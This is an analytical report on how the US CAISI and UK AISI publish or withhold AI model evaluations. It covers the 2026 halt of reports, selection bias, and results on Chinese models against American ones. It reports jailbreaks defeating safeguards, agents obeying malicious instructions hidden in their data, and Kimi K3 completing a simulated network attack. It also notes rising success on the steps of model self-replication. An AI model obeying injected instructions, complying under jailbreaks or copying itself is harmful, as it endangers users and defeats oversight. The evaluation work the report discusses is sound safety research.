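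NIST did publish a related study from the same autumn. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, covers seven applications from five organisations, in scenarios that included planning meals and keeping television plots secret. NIST released it in November 2025, about a year after the tests (NIST, 2025). The new administration therefore didn't withhold all the testing it had inherited, and a year's delay doesn't prove suppression. However, NIST did not release the study about terrorist groups and stolen data. Kennedy and colleagues, writing a year after the exercise in Arlington, still attributed it to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", though they thanked their colleagues at NIST at the end.

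The missing report described faults in products that people could already use, so its absence tends to make the published results look more reassuring. However, it came from another NIST programme and isn't one of CAISI's 40 evaluations.

### What CAISI has published

| Published | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (Anthropic) | United States |
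| Late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | United States |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | United States |
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | China |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | China |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | China |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | China |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | China |
| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | China |

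These nine reports cover three American models and eight Chinese ones. Llama, one of the American models, is a marginal inclusion because US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute (SG AISI) tested it to learn how to test a model together, not to produce new results. They ran it through three standard benchmarks and thought at least some of them were too easy to be informative.

NIST's official list of CAISI's posts leaves out the report on Kimi K2 Thinking, though the report is still online. CAISI has also published research that used particular models, such as its work on agent hijacking, but those posts weren't assessments of a model.

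The share of CAISI's evaluations that had been published depends on what the centre was counting. In its 5 May 2026 announcement, NIST described what its agreements with developers allowed, then said that CAISI had completed more than 40 "such evaluations". Read literally, this covers only tests under those agreements. Less than 5% of those had led to full reports, one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on o1. If the figure covers every evaluation, six were public, or less than 15%. If it counts models, eight were public, or less than 20%.

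All three reports on American models come from the last months of the Biden administration, and all six on Chinese models come from September 2025 or later. CAISI hasn't published a report mainly about an American model for two years, although it has kept testing American models. The reports on Chinese models still use American ones for comparison. According to GovCon Exec's *NIST Review*, the first DeepSeek report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones.

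British publications are harder to count this way. UK AISI often pools several models in one article, so the number of articles is a poor measure of how many results are missing.

### The deletion and the halt of 2026

The figure of 40 came from NIST's announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a page that is no longer on the agency's website. NIST posted it on a Tuesday. By the following Monday afternoon the link led to an error message, and later to the centre's general page, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The Commerce Department gave no explanation. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign.

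That is a plausible reason for delaying an announcement, but the page stayed down after Trump signed the order on 2 June. The deletion left the agreements in place but removed the fullest public description of them, along with the count that let outsiders see how few results had been published.

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. CAISI was to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details. Officials were growing more worried at the time that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave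 the instruction. Its report is better evidence of his role than the small tracking site that also named him.

Nobody has announced an end date for the pause. A White House official said the administration had finished the testing framework required by the order on schedule, by 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. If the pause was meant to last only until the framework was finished, it should have ended by then.

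### What stopped and what continued

The centre has continued to publish some research. The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in an article carried by ABC News, that it "has stopped publishing its research", but this is wrong if taken literally. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, five weeks after news of the halt. The full version, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long. The Kimi K3 post followed six days later, and the GLM-5.3 assessment came after Z.ai released that model in August. Under its newest name, the centre has also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do a task. It is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

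| Activity | After June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing American models | Continued, according to Transformer's sources |
| Reports mainly about American models | None, but there had been none since December 2024 |
| Reports on Chinese models' abilities and safeguards | Continued |
| Results on Chinese censorship and propaganda | Missing from the July reports |
| Guidance for other testers | Continued |
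| Announcements and other contact with the public | Restricted, according to Gold's sources |

When the instruction to halt came, eighteen months had already passed since the last report on an American model, which covered o1. The instruction made the lack of reports official and removed the hope that CAISI might resume them on its own. It can't explain the earlier gap, which may have resulted from the unpublished terms of the company agreements, the new mandate, or staff guessing what the administration wanted, as NIST's officials reportedly had.

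The instruction also didn't visibly slow the reports on Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report came eleven weeks after the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had come twenty weeks after the previous report. Officials either exempted Chinese models or relaxed the instruction within weeks, but no public document shows which.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models have stopped including results on how often the models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI was still measuring this in December 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking. In a letter of 13 August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the party, complained that such results were missing from the latest evaluations and pointed out that the AI Action Plan had told the centre to publish them "as appropriate". CAISI's post on Kimi K3 covered only hacking, so the omission there is unsurprising,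 but its summary of the broader GLM-5.2 report doesn't mention censorship either.

The omission of the censorship results is hard to explain if the White House publishes whatever makes China look bad. The results made China look bad, the administration's own plan had asked for them, and they contained nothing that would help hackers or weapons makers. CAISI may simply have been short of staff and more worried about hacking.

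Khanna's letter probably also explains the Associated Press's statement that Congress had begun asking in August why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely "certain AI systems" performed. Khanna had asked that month about both the missing censorship results and the order blocking model reports. The phrase "certain AI systems" fits the evidence much better than the claim that the centre has stopped publishing altogether.

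### How selection changes the picture

Suppose an institute runs 40 tests and 12 give alarming results. It accurately reports the results it publishes, but it chooses which ones to publish.

| Policy | Alarming results published | Other results published | Alarming share of public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 12 of 12 | 28 of 28 | 30% |
| Favour alarming results | 9 of 12 | 3 of 28 | 75% |
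| Favour reassuring results | 2 of 12 | 14 of 28 | 12.5% |

The same 40 tests can make AI look six times as alarming under one publication policy as under another, even though all the numbers published under both are accurate.

The size of the distortion depends on how much likelier one kind of result is to come out than the other. If the institute publishes a fraction *r* of its alarming results and a fraction *s* of the rest, then

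public odds of alarm = true odds of alarm × *r*/*s*.

Suppose 12 of an institute's 40 test results are alarming and 28 are reassuring, a ratio of 3 to 7. If the institute favours alarming results and publishes 9 of the 12 but only 3 of the 28, an alarming result is seven times as likely to be published as a reassuring one, and the published ratio is 3 to 1. If it favours reassuring results and publishes 2 of the 12 and 14 of the 28, an alarming result is only a third as likely to be published as a reassuring one, and the published ratio is 1 to 7. The second selection is misleading even though it includes more results, 16 instead of 12.

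By the same formula, publishing very few results needn't mislead if they are chosen at random. If an institute published four of its 40 tests this way, the published share of alarming results would match the true share on average. Any single draw could still be far off, with about a 22% chance that none of the four would be alarming.

Readers can't tell from CAISI's published reports whether the withheld American results are mostly alarming or mostly unremarkable. If CAISI has published six of 40 results and three of those are alarming, anywhere from 3 to 37 of the 40 could be alarming. The reports do show that what CAISI publishes depends on the developer's nationality, so anyone using them to compare the two countries is missing most of the American results.

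### Arguments for secrecy

The risk of misuse is the most serious reason to withhold a result. Attackers could learn from a report which model to use, which jailbreak works on it, or which step of a dangerous procedure the model handles well. This concern applies more to methods than to scores.

That reason for withholding reports doesn't fit what CAISI has published, though. On 23 July the two institutes announced that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, days before Moonshot was due to let everyone download it. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it. The developer of a closed American model can fix a weakness before the public hears about it, so publishing a report after the fix would usually be less risky. The institutes could reply that defenders needed the Kimi K3 warning quickly. They could also say that the leading American models are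 much better at hacking, so the details of those tests would be more useful to criminals. Both points are fair, but they justify leaving out details rather than withholding the whole report.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect, especially before a release. The Next Web reported that some officials have worried that early government access to models would attract foreign spies. That is a good reason to guard the laboratory's computers, but a test score published months later would give a spy very little.

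Testers may fear that a developer they embarrass will withhold its next model. The 2024 reports are slight evidence against this. The institutes wrote that publicly available jailbreaks got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in most cases, and Anthropic kept supplying models to both of them. But one mild case doesn't show how a company would respond to a seriously damaging report, particularly just before a large share sale or a vote in Congress.

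### Arguments for release

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that reports on weaknesses in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He acknowledged that the government had to worry about adversaries stealing American technology.

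Both reports Budd cited were about Chinese models. An official could have met most of the letter's requests by releasing more reports on Chinese models alone, and three weeks later CAISI published one on GLM-5.2. There is no evidence that the letter caused this. Budd's argument about research applies equally to American models, which businesses also use and whose safeguards can also fail.

Publishing test results lets outsiders disagree with the testers. In 2024 the institutes reported, without alarm, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of their biology questions but sometimes beat them when it could use specialist software. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found "significant shortcomings" in the same results and called for concern. That reading was arguably too gloomy, but anyone could check it against the institutes'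 report. When Anthropic and a government official described CAISI's view of Fable differently in the summer of 2026, readers had no published report to check.

Other laboratories can also repeat published work. The American hacking challenges for o1 and the benchmark for Kimi K3 were public. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that on 30 October Japan's AI safety institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code. So CAISI mostly publishes results that others could check, and withholds its results on unreleased American models, which they couldn't.

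### Delay and redaction

Governments have often chosen a middle course between publishing all test results and withholding them. The Biden White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) described a staged release of data after a public red-teaming event that year. The organisers would give the data to the companies to help them improve their models, then publish a full report. They also hoped to let approved researchers see the data. The findings in the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also went to Anthropic first, then to the public a few weeks after the model's release.

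UK AISI has also released old results in pooled form. In July 2026 it published previously internal evaluations showing how far open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed closed ones in hacking. Pooling protects individual developers and still shows a trend, but it hides any model that did much worse than the rest.

Delaying publication does little harm when the finding is a flaw that the developer needs time to fix, but it does more when the finding is a comparison, which newer models can make outdated. On 17 July, CAISI published its judgment that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June. On 16 July, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own hacking tests. When a delay ends, officials can also decide that a bad result is still too sensitive to publish.

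Redaction has fewer drawbacks if testers mark what they removed, as the British did with biology in 2024. A report could omit the working jailbreak but keep the success rate, the number of attempts and the comparison models. Even a bare count would help. Readers could tell from the total in the deleted May announcement that they were seeing only a small part of the centre's work, and that total was no use to an attacker.

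## What the US centre has reported about Chinese models

CAISI began reporting on Chinese models after the president instructed it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. It has since published six.

### "American AI dominates"

CAISI started with DeepSeek. It ran three of the company's models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) through 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The announcement of 30 September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, gave these main results:

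- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.
- Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times likelier than those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their data.
- Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
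- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The gap between 94% and 8% is far too large to be due to chance. CAISI also chose fairly when it tested R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model. The hijacking figure is harder to interpret, because a ratio of 12 could mean 60% against 5% or 12% against 1%. The announcement also doesn't include separate security figures for gpt-oss, the only American model in the test that people can download and run themselves, like DeepSeek's.

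Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went well beyond these results when he said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, so it had no evidence about foreign AI in general.

The claim of dominance holds for GPT-5 but not for the other American models. In a table CAISI published that December, V3.1 trails GPT-5 on all eight benchmarks, but it beats Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern with its own index of ability, which puts GPT-5 at 150.0, Opus 4 at 143.1, R1-0528 at 141.8 and gpt-oss at 139.6. The margins of error for Opus 4 and R1-0528 overlap.

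### The later reports

CAISI has not used such a headline again. The titles of its next four reports just name the model and describe the work as an evaluation or assessment, and none of the reports quotes a minister.

| Published | Model | Main American comparisons | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model so far, behind the American leaders |
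| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | The American models best at hacking | Well behind them, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

CAISI was mildly dismissive of Kimi K2 Thinking in its report, calling the model "only a modest improvement" on V3.1 and noting that in its first month people had downloaded it a tenth as often as R1 in the same period. The report's table shows Kimi narrowly beating GPT-5 on one set of maths problems, but the text doesn't mention this result.

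The GLM-5.2 report is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that CAISI only looks for faults in Chinese products. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model, and none succeeded. It also sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks when testers didn't say the purpose was criminal. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI's summary called the results "mixed", which seems right.

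The American models in these safeguard tests were versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, running with the filters their developers add for the public. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as a company hosting it would probably do. This is a sensible way to compare what customers would get, but some of the difference comes from GLM-5.2 being open-weight, not from its being Chinese. An American open-weight model would also lack the filters, and anyone can remove the refusals from either model.

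UK AISI and CAISI tested only Kimi K3's hacking ability, and the way Moonshot was hosting the model limited them to a few tests. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

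Kimi K3's distance behind American models depends on which ones it is compared with. The institutes used "the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". Two weeks earlier, CAISI had recorded 57% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, but 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8, which are not far above Kimi K3's 32%. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2 rose from 21% in CAISI's earlier results to 24% in the joint post, with no explanation.

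Kimi K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The best American models had succeeded in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, so the test shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but not how reliably. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once somebody gave it access to their networks. They also warned that the simulated network had no active defenders.

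Lutnick again celebrated, this time in his own post, writing that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and crediting American innovators. That was accurate, but his patriotic post made the risk look smaller by leaving out the completed attack. Anyone would be able to download the model a few days later, and to a small business the attack mattered more than America's lead.

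The last report in the series on NIST's list of the centre's updates is about GLM-5.3. Its developer, Z.ai, gave the first warning about the model. According to Axios, the company announced on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Japan's AI safety institute later found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, 日本時事新聞 reported. Because the developer and testers from a third country described the same jump in ability, concern about this model can be explained without rivalry with China.

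### How the ability scale works

To compare V4 Pro with other models, CAISI combined the benchmark results into a single score. It adapted item response theory, a method that test designers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the models are the students. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

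*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

A model whose ability, *θ*, equals the task's difficulty, *δ*, succeeds half the time. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are e^(*θ* − *δ*). If two models attempt the same task, *δ* cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI then rescales *θ* to work like chess Elo ratings, so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds.

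GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The gap is 460 points, so on any given task GPT-5.5's odds of success should be about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). The difference in their success rates depends on how hard the task is.

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

No single benchmark in the report shows a fourteenfold difference in the odds of success. On PortBench, for example, where models rewrite programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 4.5 times as high. This is consistent with the statistical model, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, which lowers the ratio. If half the tasks were like the first row of the table and half like the last, V4 Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 about 80%, and GPT-5.5's odds would be about 4 times as high.

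CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, or 11 to 18 times the odds. The margin doesn't cover the bigger assumption that one number can describe a model's ability at everything from geometry to hacking. V4 Pro fits that assumption poorly. It nearly matches GPT-5.5 on competition maths, at 96% or 97% against 96% to 100%, but on a set of difficult hacking challenges it scores 32% and GPT-5.5 scores 71%.

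### Is the gap really eight months?

CAISI's most quoted claim about V4 Pro is that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months, since they put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The two sides had used different tests. An anonymous commenter in an online discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, suggested that either DeepSeek had tuned its model to do well on public benchmarks, or the US government was reporting that American models win "on benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter added that testers can skew a comparison just by overlooking more bugs when they test some models than others.

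CAISI's report addresses both suspicions. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. To check that it was running the model properly, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a set of graduate-level science questions. A dated public list of the benchmarks would make the first answer more convincing. The reproduced score is little evidence that CAISI ran the model properly on agent tasks, where the tools that testers provide matter more.

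The complaint about private benchmarks is also weaker than it sounds. Of the nine benchmarks, V4 Pro trailed most clearly on three. The set of hacking challenges is public, and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, a private organisation. Only the third, PortBench, is both secret and CAISI's own, and V4 Pro would still be well behind without it.

A better criticism is that CAISI's weighting widened the gap. It counted five subjects equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning had only one current benchmark each, so the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst made up about half the weight of the nine. CAISI had also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the challenges. A tester who gave more weight to science and maths would have found a smaller gap using the same results. Still, equal weights are a natural choice, and nobody has shown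 that CAISI chose them to hurt DeepSeek.

The estimated lag in months also depends on how the Chinese model is matched to American ones. American models improve in jumps, so a Chinese model usually scores between two of them. Suppose that American models scored 700 last August and 900 in December, and that a Chinese model scores 800 in April. The lag is eight months if measured from the August model, which the Chinese model has passed, and four months if measured from the December model, which it hasn't reached. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that the first method overstates the lag and the second understates it, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines. CAISI did fit trend lines, and they also gave a lag of roughly eight months.

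Most other estimates of the lag are shorter. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the institute's own hacking tasks and simulated networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry of Epoch AI, examined hacking after GLM-5.3 came out. Epoch also has two broader estimates from its general index.

| Estimate | Comparison | Gap in months |
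|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, all subjects | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |

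CAISI's eight-month estimate of the gap is at the high end, and is twice Epoch AI's average for open-weight models in the same spring. But the two organisations seem to disagree less about the difference in ability than about how many months it represents. Epoch AI describes the average gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and CAISI found almost exactly that gap for V4 Pro. On hacking, CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 is as short as any in the table. If the centre were deliberately exaggerating the American lead, it would be odd not to do so on hacking.

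CAISI's general estimate of the gap fell from eight months in May to six in July, but this does not prove that the gap shrank, because the centre changed its tests in between, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding ExploitBench. On the eight benchmarks used for both models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are mostly within two or three points of each other, and V4 Pro is slightly ahead on PortBench. UK AISI's finding that the hacking gap had narrowed since 2025 is better evidence of a trend.

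The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months shrinks. If American models gain 40 points a month, an eight-month lag is 320 points, or about six times the odds. If they speed up to 80 points a month, a six-month lag is 480 points, or about 16 times the odds. UK AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

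Some estimates state the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in China Daily, put it at about 3% by October. As a Chinese state newspaper, China Daily has as much reason to prefer a small number as Lutnick has to prefer a large one. These percentages also depend heavily on how hard the tests are. On tasks that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, a model with fourteen times the odds of success would score only nine percentage points higher.

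### Which models are cheaper

CAISI's findings on cost reversed within eight months. In September 2025 a heading in NIST's announcement said that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". The evidence covered only one American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model while performing about as well on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini.

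In May 2026 CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This time it also explained why it chose GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison. It was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers bill).

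This rule compares V4 Pro with its toughest American competitor on price. It suits a customer who wants the cheapest model of a given quality, but it doesn't show how much more the better-known American models cost. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar hacking ability. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 98% less.

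DeepSeek had also cut its prices. UK AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on V4 Pro cost $1.19. At the prices CAISI listed in May, the same run would have cost $1.45 even if every token were billed at the lowest rate. The price cut explains part of the difference between the two institutes' figures, but they differ mostly because the institutes asked different questions. CAISI deserves some credit for reporting that the Chinese model usually won, even though its method favoured the American side.

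### The missing propaganda results

CAISI last published results on Chinese propaganda in December 2025. It asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured what share of the Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, as high as for DeepSeek's R1-0528, but 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since its first report in September, so the scores in the two reports can't be compared directly.

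Because the results differ by language, a business that uses a Chinese model in English may see far less propaganda than the first report's headline figure of "four times as many" narratives suggests. By splitting the results by language, CAISI made its earlier warning look less urgent for most American users.

The May report on V4 Pro contained no propaganda results and no tests of hijacking or jailbreaks. The July report on GLM-5.2 included the security tests again, but not the propaganda ones. The White House didn't tell CAISI to pause its public reports until June, so the pause can't be why the propaganda results were first left out.

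In the August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for disinformation, propaganda and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. He also asked about the security failures of Kimi K3 and how the department would manage the risk from Chinese models without a permanent director. He wanted answers by 1 September.

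Khanna argued that the subject was becoming more important. He cited a Chinese editor who had described AI as an "action tool" for reaching foreign audiences, and noted that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind. He also called the missing results a "refusal to publish", which goes further than the evidence. The Action Plan leaves officials to decide whether to publish, and no official has said whether the centre still runs the tests.

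A staff shortage is a plausible explanation, because propaganda tests need many questions in several languages and people who can judge the answers. Officials may also have wanted to avoid irritating Beijing. Or, after Lutnick accused the old institute of censorship, they may have disliked a test that requires the government to decide which political statements are misleading. No published evidence favours one explanation over the others. Readers of the newer reports could easily assume that the problem has gone away.

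### Politics in the subject, the framing and the measurements

The choice to evaluate Chinese models was plainly political, since the president ordered it in his plan. That doesn't make any of the results wrong, and the models were worth testing.

Politics also shaped the framing of the first report, where the headline and Lutnick's quotation presented Chinese AI as both weak and dangerous. One would expect this from a body that must assess a rival and promote its own country's industry. The later reports mostly lack this framing, even though the president and commerce secretary were the same. CAISI's staff may have wanted to protect their reputation with other researchers, who could repeat the tests. The results may also have become harder to boast about. By July the centre was describing a Chinese model that had better safeguards than its predecessors and was as capable as a six-month-old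 American one.

The measurements show much less sign of politics. Some of CAISI's choices favoured the American models, such as its rule for comparing costs. It also measured the ability of closed American models without their outer filters, so they performed better than the versions the public can use. Other choices helped the Chinese models. For the maths questions, for instance, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. A small bias in the tests could still go unnoticed, because independent estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ by several months.

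The best way to check whether CAISI's wording is harsher for Chinese models would be to compare its report on an American model with similar faults, and the closest case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Public jailbreaks defeated that model's safeguards in most of the 2024 tests, but the American and British institutes neutrally titled their report a pre-deployment evaluation. A year later, CAISI found that a common jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for newer American models, and put "Shortcomings and Risks" in the headline. Standards had risen since the 2024 tests, so DeepSeek partly deserved the harsher verdict. CAISI could remove the doubt by running its current safeguard tests on an American open-weight model and publishing the result under the same kind of title as the GLM-5.2 report.

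## What the UK institute has reported before and after its change of name

UK AISI published its first detailed test results in May 2024, nine months before ministers renamed it, and has published many more since. If the new emphasis on security influenced its findings, the topics it chose or the way it described its results might have changed. The topics did change, but work on loss of control grew most, and ministers had left that subject out of the press release announcing the new name.

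### Topics before and after February 2025

UK AISI's blog lists 97 posts from February 2024 to late October 2026, 25 under the old name and 72 under the new one. The table sorts them by main subject, based on their titles and one-line summaries. A few could reasonably go in a different row.

| Main subject | Before (25 posts) | After (72 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, including oversight and misbehaviour by models | 2 | 18 |
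| Hacking and cyber defence | 1 | 8 |
| Safeguards and model security | 1 | 6 |
| Persuasion and similar influence on people | 1 | 4 |
| Crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse | 0 | 3 |
| Work, resilience and other social effects | 1 | 4 |
| Biology and chemistry | 2 | 2 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| Tests covering several risks, tools, partnerships, other news | 17 | 27 |

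The institute posted about twice a month before the renaming and three or four times a month after it, so shares are a fairer comparison than totals. The share of posts about loss of control rose from 8% to 25%, and the share about hacking from 4% to 11%. Posts about persuasion and similar influence went from 4% to 6%, but this change means little because each post from before the renaming accounts for four percentage points.

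The posts on crime are the clearest sign of the new mandate. The institute published none before it was renamed in February 2025, and the first came out within five months of the change. All eight posts on hacking since the renaming appeared in 2026, at least a year after it, when models had become much better at hacking. Ministers' instructions might have taken a year to lead to publications, but the models' progress explains the timing at least as well.

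Posts mainly about biology or chemistry almost disappeared after the institute was renamed. It published none until 26 October 2026, when it published two. It was still testing models on both subjects, so secrecy is a more likely explanation than lost interest.

The institute published no post devoted to bias in either period, so the renaming didn't end a visible series of reports on it, although longer posts may include work on bias that their titles don't mention. Changes of staff may explain the gap better than the mandate does. Buckley (2024), in *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, noted the loss of Rumman Chowdhury, a researcher known for her work on algorithmic bias. That same month Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts. Summerfield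 went on to study persuasion and people's attachment to AI, which fits his background. Both changes came a year before the renaming.

### The first results, May 2024

The first detailed results covered five models that the public was already using. UK AISI named them after colours and didn't identify their developers. It gave them three tries at each of 105 hacking challenges. The best models solved more than half of the 83 challenges aimed at high-school students but struggled with those aimed at university students. On more than 600 questions about chemistry and biology, most models did about as well as experts with PhDs or similar experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Two models completed 20 to 40% of the software tasks that would take a person less than an hour. None completed any of the longer tasks.

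The results on safeguards were worse for the companies. Most models usually refused direct harmful requests, though one complied with 28% of the institute's private set of harmful questions. Under simple attacks, all four models in this part of the study complied at least once in five tries with almost every question. Counting one success in several tries raises the figure, as it did for o1. A model with a 45% chance of complying on each independent try would comply at least once in five about 95% of the time. The measure is still sensible because an attacker can try again, and the institute also reported results for single tries.

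UK AISI called the models "highly vulnerable" but referred to them by colour names, so no developer had to respond in public. Each developer privately received the detailed findings on its own model. The models' failures on long tasks were mildly reassuring to people who worried about loss of control.

UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced the results alongside the good news of a new office in San Francisco. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the office "British leadership in AI in action" in City AM's *UK’s AI Safety Institute set to open in San Francisco*.

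### The Frontier AI Trends Report and its press release

In December 2025 the institute pooled two years of results on more than 30 models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* again left the models unnamed. Its main findings included these:

- The best models completed about half of the hacking tasks suited to someone in the first years of the job, up from under 9% in late 2023.
- Success on simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025.
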